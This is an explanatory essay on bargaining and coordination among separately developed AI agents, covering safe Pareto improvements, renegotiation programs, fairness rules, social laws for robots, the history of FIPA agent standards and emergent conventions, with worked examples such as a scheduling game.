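Parties who disagree about what would happen without a deal may be unable to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain this with the game of Chicken. In their version, if one player dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each player 3 on average. But if each is confident that the other would swerve without a deal, each expects to get 5 by daring and refuses the coin toss.

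In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way around this problem called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to all players' strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. The parties could have their representatives accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both sides would avoid the damage of fighting and keep the same chance of getting the territory.

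The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent cares about slightly more than its real one, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target the extra goal instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) applies surrogate goals to agents built on language models.

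Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a safe Pareto improvement for Chicken by giving player 2 another option, conceding, which pays player 1 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily, because swerving always pays more. But conceding produces the largest total, so both can gain if player 1 shares the proceeds. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal what they wrote and then act as follows:

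| What they write (player 1, player 2) | What they then do | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, dare | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

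Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a player who would have dared in the original game has just as much reason to write "dare". *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the underlying assumption that players will play two games the same way if the games have the same structure and neither includes an option that is always worse than another. If that is right, the players don't need to agree on who would have won the original game, because no outcome is worse for either of them and most are better.

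This method doesn't work in the Scheduling Game. Slots 1 and 2 are already efficient, so no change can help one principal without hurting the other. Each principal's payoffs of 3 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A formula of the form *new payoff = m × old payoff + b* can leave two different numbers unchanged only if it leaves every number unchanged, so a failed meeting would still have a payoff of 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements exist in nearly every game that isn't purely competitive if the players can sell an outsider a security whose value depends on what they write, but developers would then need to find a buyer.

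### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the efficient outcomes alone and replace only the failures. Their renegotiation program contains a *default program*, which is whatever the principal would otherwise have submitted. It also contains a *renegotiation function*, which takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for everyone. Principal 1's version works like this:

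```
Renegotiator1(other), with default D1 and renegotiation function r1:
1   if other is a renegotiation program, with default D2 and function r2:
2       outcome = what D1 and D2 would do against each other
3       if r1(outcome) = r2(outcome):
4           return principal 1's action in r1(outcome)
5       else:
6           return principal 1's action in outcome
7   else:
8       return D1(other)
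```

Line 1 checks whether the other program has the same structure, so the developers still need to have adopted compatible schemes built on a shared template. Line 2 works out what would have happened without renegotiation, and line 3 checks whether both programs would replace that outcome with the same one. If they would, line 4 plays principal 1's part in the replacement; otherwise, lines 5 and 6 fall back on the default outcome. Lines 7 and 8 run the default program against any partner that doesn't renegotiate.

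In the Scheduling Game, suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and both renegotiation functions replace a failed meeting with slot 3. Each program recognizes the other in line 1 and finds in line 2 that the assistants would miss each other. In line 3 it finds that both functions return slot 3, so in line 4 it picks slot 3, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, if both principals wrap their defaults in this program and use the same renegotiation function, the change is a safe Pareto improvement. This follows from the definitions, since the function never returns an outcome worse for anyone.

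Proposition 2 addresses whether principals would choose to renegotiate on their own. Suppose principal 1 has chosen a program and is considering whether to use it as the default in a renegotiation program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or would replace the default outcome with a different one than principal 1's program would, principal 1's default plays as before. If both programs agree on a replacement, principal 1 does at least as well as before. Renegotiating therefore never lowers principal 1's expected payoff. If principals choose to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal, all of them will renegotiate.

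This reasoning requires principals to be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. If principal 1's renegotiation program doesn't reach a renegotiated outcome with another program, the other program must respond exactly as it would to the default program inside principal 1's. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because the other program has no obvious reason to treat two programs differently if both treat it the same way.

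Programs that compare texts can violate this assumption even if their designers have no hostile intent. A copy-matching program defects against its own copy if someone has wrapped that copy in a renegotiation program. Similarly, the yielding program in the Scheduling Game checks whether its partner's text is exactly "always slot 1". Suppose principal 1 thinks there is a 60% chance of facing the yielding program and a 40% chance of facing a renegotiating program whose default is "always slot 2". Submitting plain "always slot 1" has an average payoff of 1.8. If principal 1 wraps it, the text no longer matches and the yielding program picks slot 2, which lowers the average to at most 0.4. The assumption is more reasonable for programs that check their partners' behavior instead of their text.

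Renegotiation may also encourage principals to choose more demanding defaults. Suppose the yielding program does recognize the wrapped version. Let *q* be the probability that principal 1 faces the yielding program, and 1 − *q* the probability of facing a program that insists on slot 2 but replaces a failed meeting with slot 3. Insisting on slot 1 then gives principal 1 an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*, while yielding gives 1. Insisting is therefore worthwhile whenever *q* is above zero, whereas without renegotiation *q* had to be above one third.

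This could leave a principal 2 who insists on slot 2 worse off. Where principal 1 would previously have yielded, giving principal 2 a payoff of 3, principal 2 could now get 1 in slot 3. The improvement is safe as long as the defaults stay the same, but principal 2 might reasonably expect them to change and therefore refuse to renegotiate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method avoids this problem because it preserves the relative appeal of each option. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that AI systems or the people supervising them might make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements or that weaken other parties' incentives to accept them.

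### Choosing among the improvements

Proposition 2 leaves open which renegotiation function each principal will choose. Principal 1 might replace a failed meeting with slot 1 while principal 2 replaces it with slot 2. Their choices then don't match at line 3, and both principals get 0 again. The original conflict returns as a conflict over which renegotiation function to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

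DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept in place of a failure. If the sets overlap, a shared *selection function* picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

By Theorem 3, under certain assumptions, each principal can add outcomes to their set without lowering their own expected payoff, and both then get at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues, following the economist Matthew Rabin, call this pair of lowest payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between the two. Principal 1 does worst in slot 2 and principal 2 does worst in slot 1. Their lowest payoffs are both 1, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

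Suppose the principals would otherwise get (0, 0). Principal 1 adds every outcome that gives principal 2 exactly 1 and principal 1 at least 1, from (1, 1) up to (3, 1). This doesn't weaken principal 1's bargaining position, because principal 2 gets no more from any of these outcomes than from principal 1's favorite slot. Principal 2 likewise adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). If the sets contain nothing else, they overlap only at (1, 1), so the assistants meet in slot 3. If principal 2 had also accepted (3, 1), the selection function would have picked that instead, since it is better for principal 1 and no worse for principal 2. Each principal is therefore assured of 1, but not of their favorite slot.

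The outcomes a principal adds have to depend on the partner. For example, suppose principal 1 faces a program that would agree to (1.5, 0.5), the result of meeting in slot 1 half the time and not meeting otherwise. If principal 1 always accepted (1, 1), the selection function might choose it, and principal 1 would lose half a point. Against this partner, principal 1 should add only outcomes that give principal 2 exactly 1 and principal 1 at least 1.5.

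The theorem assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation and that a partner won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing others that principal 1 would have liked. The added outcomes give the partner little reason to do that. But if principal 1 also offered (2, 2), principal 2 might stop accepting (3, 1) in the hope of getting (2, 2). This is why the guarantee doesn't extend to more generous outcomes. The theorem also requires that the selection function never pick a worse result for anyone when the overlap gains outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as its original pick.

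The parties still need the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they don't have to bargain over it, because any outcome the programs can reach under one selection function is also available under every other. Suppose both sets contain slots 1 and 2, and function S picks slot 1 while function T picks slot 2. Principals who would meet in slot 1 under S can do the same under T if both shrink their sets to slot 1 alone. If they expect to adjust their sets this way, they will do equally well under either function and have no reason to prefer one.

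The principals then face a pure coordination problem, like choosing a programming language. Focal points work much better on such problems, as Crawford and colleagues' skyscraper experiment showed. But the argument works only if both principals adjust their sets. A principal who doubts that the other will adjust, and who sees that T favors them, still has a reason to insist on T.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily improve the guarantee. Proposition 5 shows that principals can renegotiate any number of times, make both sides strictly better off in each round, and still finish only slightly above the minimum. In the Scheduling Game, suppose each principal expects to finish with 2.9 because the other will eventually concede almost everything. Each therefore offers the other only another 0.01 per round for ten rounds. They finish with 1.1 each, although a shared coin toss between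 slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each. Neither acted unreasonably given their beliefs about the other, which were wrong.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Parties may be willing to share the gains fairly but disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered this problem in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He proposed that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair.

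In his example, one agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, the other thinks (11, 13) is fair, and both get 8 if they fail to agree. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. It can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have received from the equal split. Each agent could prepare a list of such concessions, for instance (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Two agents whose ideas of fairness aren't too far apart should then find a bargain that both accept.

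A commenter suggested a less wasteful rule, which gives each agent the share that the other considers fair for it, here 11 and 12. But an agent's view of fairness then has no effect on its own payoff, so, as another commenter objected, it could insist on giving the other agent very little without losing anything itself. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

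Yudkowsky later proposed a version that uses chance. Suppose one party proposes how to divide 10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the responder considers 5 fair and the proposer wants to keep 6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, which is less than it would get by proposing an even split. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on this problem, uses an acceptance probability of 83%, which gives the proposer an average of 4.98 and the responder 3.32. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's further advice that the proposer's average should fall as the offer becomes less fair.

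The table compares this rule with how people behaved in a study that *Ultimatum Game* cites.

| Proposer keeps | Rule: accept with probability below | Responder's average at that limit | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 20% | 1.80 |

People refused unfair offers more often than was needed to make those offers unprofitable. Refusing only as often as needed wastes less when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. An agent that refused everything below its fair share would get nothing from a partner who sincerely thought that share was 4.99 instead of 5.

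Programs are well suited to this rule because a partner can read the acceptance probabilities in the code before making an offer. In the Scheduling Game, suppose principal 2 considers a shared coin toss fair, which would give each side an average payoff of 2, but principal 1 insists on slot 1. Principal 2's program should accept with a probability below 2/3, so that principal 1 averages less than 2. If a refusal leads to slot 3 instead of a failed meeting, principal 1 gets a payoff of 1 even after a refusal, so the limit falls to 1/2. Principal 2 then loses nothing by refusing, because slots 1 and 3 both give principal 2 a payoff of 1.

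Some waste may be unavoidable. *Ultimatum Game* describes a proof by Stuart Armstrong that any bargaining solution that is always efficient gives agents some incentive to lie about what they want. It also acknowledges that nobody has derived Yudkowsky's rule, or its idea of a fair share, from more basic principles of rational choice.

The rule also doesn't remove the advantage of committing first. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* pointed out that publishing acceptance probabilities has no effect on a proposer who has already fixed a low offer. Another asked why a responder who can commit first should stop at a fair share instead of demanding nearly everything. *Ultimatum Game* recommends treating a deliberately stubborn program like any other unfair proposer. If someone has built a robot that refuses anything below 9, others should offer it 9 at most 55% of the time, so that its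 builder gains nothing from the design. This discourages people from building such robots if they expect others to follow the rule, but it can't help two parties who have already committed to incompatible demands.

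## The view that developers should fix a standard before deployment

Negotiation can fail because the parties committed themselves before it started. Advocates of a standard want developers to agree on a written specification before they write and deploy their programs. Developers then wouldn't have to guess which program others find obvious, and their programs wouldn't have to handle every design they might meet.

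### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) made an early case for this approach in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a Stanford plan to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. One programmer couldn't realistically control all the robots, and would have to rewrite everything whenever someone added another. The robots could instead resolve conflicts as they arose, but they might then have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents many of these conflicts. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a rule a *social law*, and designing it in advance *offline* design.

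They tested the idea on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns. Under their first law, every robot follows a single winding loop through all the squares. The robots never collide, but one may need about *n*² steps to reach a nearby square. Their second law sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid and each can detect its immediate neighbors, this law adds only about 2*n* units of time to a trip. On a large grid, a trip that would take *n* units with no other robots present then takes about 3*n*, and each programmer still chooses their own robot's route.

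In their general model, a social law is a set of pairs (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the situations in which the law forbids it. For instance, *a* might be "enter the junction" and φ "another robot got here first". An agent in state *s* that takes action *a* under law *L* can end up in any state in the set

T(*s*, *a*, *L*)

An agent's action may lead to any of several states because the result also depends on what the other agents do. A stricter law can reduce the number of possible states, which helps the agent plan, but it also leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from. The designers list the states that agents may need to reach. A law is *useful* if an agent in any listed state can reach any other listed state by a legal plan, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

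Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. Designers can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an agent has to get through a series of steps, and each action available at a step works only if the law forbids its opposite. Forbidding an action therefore helps at one step but may remove the only way through another. Finding a useful law then amounts to solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that computer scientists have long known to be hard.

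Designers have to solve this problem only once, which makes the result less discouraging. The problem also becomes manageable if an agent's state divides into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a small, fixed number of laws affect each one. The theorem concerns agents with a fixed list of states and actions, not programs that read each other's code, but it suggests that developers should divide a standard into parts that interact as little as possible.

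### How much to agree on

Developers don't have to settle everything in advance. Clifton describes three degrees of coordination among principals.

Developers could coordinate most fully by building a single agent together. That would leave no agreement between agents to enforce, but Clifton thinks it is unclear how likely principals are to do this. A commenter on his post saw advantages in having many agents, because a single agent creates a single point of failure and could concentrate power.

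Principals could instead build separate agents but jointly choose their learning algorithms. Together, the algorithms would maximize an agreed measure of welfare and punish any agent that departs from the plan. In Clifton's example of two teams with different fair solutions to the game of Chicken, both would train their agents to alternate, or both would train them to equalize payoffs.

The least demanding option is to agree only on procedures for high-stakes encounters, such as those that could escalate into destructive conflict. The principals would settle how their agents judge the fairness of proposed deals, punish an agent that rejects the fairest one, and form beliefs about each other. Each developer would decide everything else. Two scheduling assistants might still miss a meeting, but the loss would be small. A more serious risk is that only one agent considers an encounter high-stakes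 and follows the procedure.

### What the standard would have to contain

Clifton doesn't write out a full standard, but the ways in which cooperative programs fail indicate what it would have to cover.

Reading a partner's code is useless if its developer published one program and is running another. A developer who publishes FairBot but secretly runs "always defect" gets 4 from every partner that relies on the published code. So the developers have to define what counts as the program. For an agent built on a language model, this might include the model's weights, its prompt and the tools it can use. They also need a way to check that the published program is the one running, perhaps through an inspector all sides trust. Finally, they need a rule for what happens if the check fails.

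Programs that search for proofs need a common proof system and a minimum search budget. They also need a limit on the length of their partners' code, because the proof that a long program cooperates may be too long to find. Limits on numerical parameters can be just as important. For example, suitable caps on FairBot's ε and PrudentBot's θ would keep the two compatible. Developers would still need to test the permitted designs against each other, because plausible programs can behave unexpectedly.

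A program may also never finish. The simplest remedy is to count a program as defecting if it hasn't decided within a certain number of steps, but everyone has to use the same number. Suppose developer 1's program needs eight million steps and developer 2's program waits for only five million. Developer 2's program then defects. Developer 1's program can predict this from the code, so it defects too, and each developer gets 1 instead of 3. The limit should be in steps, not seconds, because the same program runs faster on some machines than on others.

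Developers have to fix the selection rule and the disagreement outcome together, because many rules measure each party's gain from what it would get without a deal. Suppose both assistants in the Scheduling Game apply Nash's formula and use a shared random number between 0 and 1 to choose between slots 1 and 2. If a failed meeting is worth 0 to both principals, the formula gives each of them 2, so the assistants should pick slot 1 when the number is below 0.5. If a failed meeting is instead worth 1 to principal 1, the formula gives 2.5 to principal 1 and 1.5 to principal 2, and the threshold rises to 0.75. If the assistants assume different disagreement outcomes, they will choose different slots a quarter of the time. These payoffs are also illustrative, but the problem arises with any rule that measures gains this way.

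Finally, the standard has to specify how developers can update it. Each program could list the versions it supports, and two programs could use the newest version they both list. Old versions could remain valid until a fixed date, so that one company's upgrade doesn't immediately cut it off from the rest. The rule for choosing a version has to stay the same across versions, because programs need to apply it before they have chosen one.

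### Why agents may need to agree on beliefs

Agents that follow all these rules may still clash if they have different beliefs. Principals often have private information, such as what their technology can do, that doesn't appear in their agents' code. Game theorists usually assume that all players start with the same probabilities for what this information might be, called a *common prior*. Clifton argues that separately developed agents won't have a common prior by default, and he calls the problem of choosing one the *prior selection problem*.

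In his example, a threatener demands resources from a target and may or may not have committed itself to carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Both sides do worst if the threat is carried out. Suppose, for illustration, that the target loses 4 by yielding and 10 if the threatener carries out the threat. If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so it yields only if *p* is above 40%. A threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the target to yield, so its decision depends on what it thinks *p* is.

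| Threatener's guess at the target's estimate | Target's actual estimate | Result | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | Threatener carries out the threat | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | Target yields | 4 |
| 30% | 30% | No threat | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | No threat | 0 |

In the first row, both sides act sensibly given what they believe. The target expects to lose only 3 by refusing, but the threatener thinks the target expects to lose 6. This can't happen if both use the same estimate, because then they agree on whether the target will yield. The target can still be extorted under a shared estimate, losing 4 if the estimate is 60% but nothing if it is 30%. Principals will therefore want a low shared estimate if they expect to receive threats and a high one if they expect to make them.

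Clifton argues that agreeing on a belief can make sense, even though beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence, because many starting beliefs can be reasonable, especially for an agent with limited reasoning power. Agents can also learn little about each other's private information from observation. If the agent is a neural network, its "beliefs" may be a complicated property that its developer never explicitly chose.

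The agents could report their estimates and use the average, but the target would have a reason to understate its estimate. If the target truthfully reports 30% and the threatener reports 60%, the average is 45% and the target yields. By reporting 10% instead, the target can lower the average to 35%, and the threatener then has no reason to make the threat.

Clifton suggests that principals instead agree on a *loss function*, a formula that scores how badly an estimate fits data that both agents have observed. Both agents would use the estimate with the lowest loss. Suppose both have seen 20 past threats, and the threatener was really committed in 9 of them. If the formula adds up the squared errors, the best estimate is 45% and the target yields. If it adds up the absolute errors, the best estimate is 0, because most of the threats were empty, and the target refuses. So the principals have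 to specify the formula and which data count, rather than just agree to "follow the data". Clifton leaves open how agents should decide when to use such a procedure. He also notes that two agents might have entirely different models of the game.

### What happened to FIPA's standards

Developers have already tried to set standards for software agents in advance. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit organization, began work in 1996. *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997) traces the idea to December 1995. One reason it gives is that some agent technologies would be useful only with standards. According to FIPA's original website, its first specification had seven parts and underwent field trials until October 1998. By 2000, FIPA had listed its 1997 and 1998 specifications as obsolete and told developers of existing systems to follow newer ones (FIPA, 2000).

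*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPA's standards, which specified message types such as "inform" and "request", along with services for finding other agents and delivering messages. The standards also specified whole conversations, including the contract net, in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent chooses among the bids. The meaning of each message depended on the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agents involved.

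Researchers built working systems on these standards, most often with a toolkit called JADE. But Petrova and colleagues report that the standards never spread widely on the open Web, and *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) finds that they were used only in academic and defense projects. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls FIPA a failed attempt at standardization. Official recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, although it came late, in June 2005, when FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE, a large engineering association.

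Researchers have offered several explanations. Petrova and colleagues emphasize that the standards were complex and fitted the Web poorly. Web services mostly handle each request separately, while FIPA's agents had to keep track of long conversations. The survey also argues that the agents of the time weren't capable enough to make complex standards worth adopting. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that debates about the meaning of messages had crowded out practical problems developers needed to solve.

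Another explanation is that nobody could check whether an agent was complying. An agent that sends an "inform" message is supposed to believe the message's content, but an outsider can't observe its beliefs. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers with otherwise different views agreed that FIPA's definitions of what messages mean were unsuitable for open systems. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, recount that in about 2001 or 2002 FIPA asked for alternatives based on publicly observable facts, but then kept its original approach. Jones had submitted one of the alternatives, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

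If FIPA's main problem was weak agents, a new cooperation standard could do better now. If the problem was that the meaning of its messages couldn't be verified, a standard based on what programs do has an advantage, because other programs can check a program's behavior from its code. But a rule about beliefs could have the same weakness as FIPA's messages if nobody can tell what a neural network believes.

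The most relevant evidence may come from a series of experiments called Agentcities. According to Petrova and colleagues, even agents that complied with the standards needed additional agreements before they could work together. Developers of cooperative programs could also need additional agreements if their standard omits a time limit or a rule for breaking ties.

Newer protocols specify less. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents from different developers find each other and delegate tasks. *LAP* (2026) describes the contract net as a direct ancestor of A2A's way of handling tasks, so part of FIPA's work has survived. But *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A and similar protocols standardize the format of messages and leave their meaning open. Two agents can then exchange a valid message and interpret it differently.

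### Uses that nobody foresaw

A standard that developers write in advance may not suit what agents later do, and a poor one could be hard to abandon. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that offline design is sometimes infeasible because designers don't know what the agents will be like or because the agents change over time. In a July 2025 mailing-list post, for example, Chopra criticized FIPA's standard conversations for covering only a handful of patterns.

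Munindar Singh, another of the nine researchers, argued that no fixed set of message types can be adequate, because meaning depends on context. A price quote in a shop is usually a firm offer, but on a stock market it may only report the last trade. He proposed that each community define its own terms and that the common standard specify only how to add, narrow or broaden them.

Developers could also choose laws that restrict agents as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals, as *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposed. This gives an agent the most freedom to adapt without interfering with others if its abilities or goals later change.

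Both replies have a drawback, because a standard that leaves a choice open can't coordinate that choice. In the Scheduling Game, a standard that required only an efficient outcome would permit both slot 1 and slot 2, so the assistants could still choose different slots. Developers can add rules later, but someone has to write them. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) notes that A2A allows extensions, but none of its four official examples addresses governance.

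### Signatories who don't comply

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law, but asked what would happen if some didn't. Tennenholtz (1998) took up this question in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointing out that when each agent has a different designer, obeying some laws may be irrational. He called a law *stable* if neither agent gains by breaking it while the other obeys. His agents judge each option by its worst possible result.

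Under this assumption, a law that allows several actions can be stable when one that prescribes a single action isn't. Suppose two robots share two charging docks, and robot 1 is supposed to wait. It gets 2 if it waits, 3 if it takes a free dock, and 0 if it drives into an occupied one, but taking a free dock uses power that robot 2 needs. If the law sends robot 2 to the left dock, robot 1 gains by taking the right one. If robot 2 may use either dock, robot 1 can't be sure which is free, so a cautious robot waits rather than risk getting 0.

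Tennenholtz also showed that some situations have no stable law. Robot 1 would face no risk if it could read in robot 2's code which dock robot 2 would choose.

But programs that can read each other's code can also enforce an agreement in a different way, which is the basis of Tennenholtz's later folk theorem for program games. A developer who abandons the agreed program gains nothing, because the other programs detect the change and respond. This works only if the published code is the code that runs, so verifying that match matters more than the signatures on the agreement.

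Signatories also have to decide how to treat developers who never signed. Copy-matching programs would reject all outsiders, while DUPOC would accept some. Rejecting all outsiders gives them a stronger reason to join, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a signatory scores 2 points less each time it rejects an outsider that would have cooperated.

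## The view that conventions should emerge in use

A standard can cover only what its designers foresee. Shoham and Tennenholtz argued for designing social laws in advance, but two years later their *On the emergence of social conventions* (1997) considered situations where advance design fails. In those situations, agents could adapt to one another until they all behave alike, much as software standards often spread before anyone makes them official.

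Their example is a plant where robots have worked for five years. When a new batch of parts arrives, the robots can join them with either of two attachment widgets, both introduced three years ago. But two robots that choose different widgets face a costly conversion when they fit their parts together. The designer couldn't have told the robots which widget to use, because neither existed when the robots were built, but could have given them a rule for learning from experience.

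### A rule for learning

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied a rule called *highest cumulative reward*. Agents meet in random pairs, and each agent totals the reward it has received from each of its two actions over some recent period. It switches if the other action has brought more reward than the one it is using. An agent doesn't need to know the rules of the game or what happens in the rest of the population. The rule also can't refer to particular actions or agents, since the designer doesn't know what they will be.

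In the simplest game, both agents gain 1 if they choose the same action and lose 1 if they don't. If an agent has used only action A and has failed more often than it has succeeded, its total is negative for A and zero for B, so it switches to B.

The rule works only if a failure counts as a loss. Two developers get 1 each if their wordings of the copy-matching program differ, and 3 each if they match. With those payoffs, the total for A is positive however often A fails, so an agent would never try B. Developers would first have to subtract some number between 1 and 3 from each payoff. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their rule depends on which payoff is set to zero, and suggest that agents could measure payoffs against their average so far.

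They proved that, in a class of games that includes this one and the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a long enough memory will almost certainly reach a convention if they play for long enough, and then never leave it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the convention is cooperation. In simulations, however, cooperation emerged too slowly for most practical purposes. It also lasts only because every agent follows the rule. In their version of the game, agents get 1 each if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 3, so a developer could gain by submitting an agent that ignored the rule and defected.

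### How quickly a convention forms

Shoham and Tennenholtz simulated 100 agents that started with random actions and remembered everything. In 3,010 of 4,000 runs, more than 85% of the agents were using the same action after 800 meetings. Agents that erased their records whenever they switched actions did better, reaching that level in 3,298 runs. Old records can mislead an agent because they describe how other agents behaved before adapting.

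The best memory covered the last 2*n* to 3*n* meetings in the population, where *n* is the number of agents. With a memory of 3*n*, all the agents agreed after fewer than 3*n* log *n* meetings. For 100 agents, that limit is about 1,400 meetings (using natural logarithms), or 28 per agent. No rule of this kind can do much better as the population grows, because an agent that starts with the losing action needs at least one meeting before it can switch, and random pairing leaves a few agents waiting a long time for one.

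More options slowed the process only moderately. The number of successful runs halved only when the number of options more than quadrupled. Infrequent updates also slowed the process. When agents waited more than about 100 meetings between updates, they did better if they discarded their older records at each update.

The delays matter because either a program could change its own scheme as it gains experience, or its developer could revise it between releases. Revisions are slow, and the program may have many failed encounters before the next one. A program that changes its own scheme adapts faster but is harder for its partners to analyze, since its behavior depends on its memory as well as its code. DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will, would need to read both.

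The points a program loses while learning a convention matter less the more encounters it has afterward. Suppose 100 programs start evenly divided between two wordings of the copy-matching program and need 28 meetings each to agree. On average, at most about half of those meetings fail, and a program loses 2 points per failure, so it loses no more than about 28 points while learning. That is small if the program goes on to have thousands of encounters, but a program that expects only 30 will be learning for nearly all of them.

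### Rare mistakes and the long run

Under the rule above, either action can become the convention. Two models from 1993 predict which one a population will use in the long run. One is by the economist H. Peyton Young, and the other is by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*.

In the model described in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015), players see a sample of what others did recently and usually choose the best response to it. Occasionally they choose something else, through experimentation or inattention. These deviations eventually move the population out of any convention, where it would otherwise stay, but some conventions are much harder to leave than others. As deviations become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that is hardest to leave. In symmetric games with two players, two options and two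 possible conventions, this is the risk-dominant one, which is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what others will do.

An illustration shows why. Suppose two programs gain 2 each if both use scheme A, 1 each if both use scheme B, and nothing if their schemes differ. Let *p* be the share of partners that use A. A newcomer expects 2*p* from A and 1 − *p* from B, so A is the better choice when

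2*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/3

The *tipping point* for A is one third. Once more than a third of partners use A, newcomers choose it, which raises its share further. The population moves from A to B only if more than two thirds of partners use B.

Now suppose there are 30 programs. Each round, every program chooses the best response to what all 30 did in the round before, but picks the wrong scheme 5% of the time. If all of them use B, at least 11 must pick A by mistake in the same round to start a switch, and a switch in the other direction takes at least 21 such mistakes. The table shows how long each switch takes on average for 30 programs and for six.

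| Number of programs | Mistakes needed to leave B | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave A | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | about 450 rounds | 5 | about 560,000 rounds |
| 30 | 11 | about 9 million rounds | 21 | more than 10²⁰ rounds |

So both populations spend nearly all their time at A in the long run. But 30 programs that start at B could stay there for millions of rounds, far longer than anyone is likely to use them. The prediction is therefore more useful for small groups, or for programs that each see only a few others, than for a large population where each program sees all the others.

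In this example the winning convention is also the better one for everyone, but a worse convention can win too. For the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.6, the tipping point against "always defect" is 75%, so a population choosing between the two would spend most of its time defecting.

The result also assumes that mistakes are equally likely under either convention. With different mistake rates, the population could spend most of its time at either one. For example, it could spend most of its time at B instead of A if developers experimented constantly while using A and almost never while using B.

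### Language models that agree on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions without a designer. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

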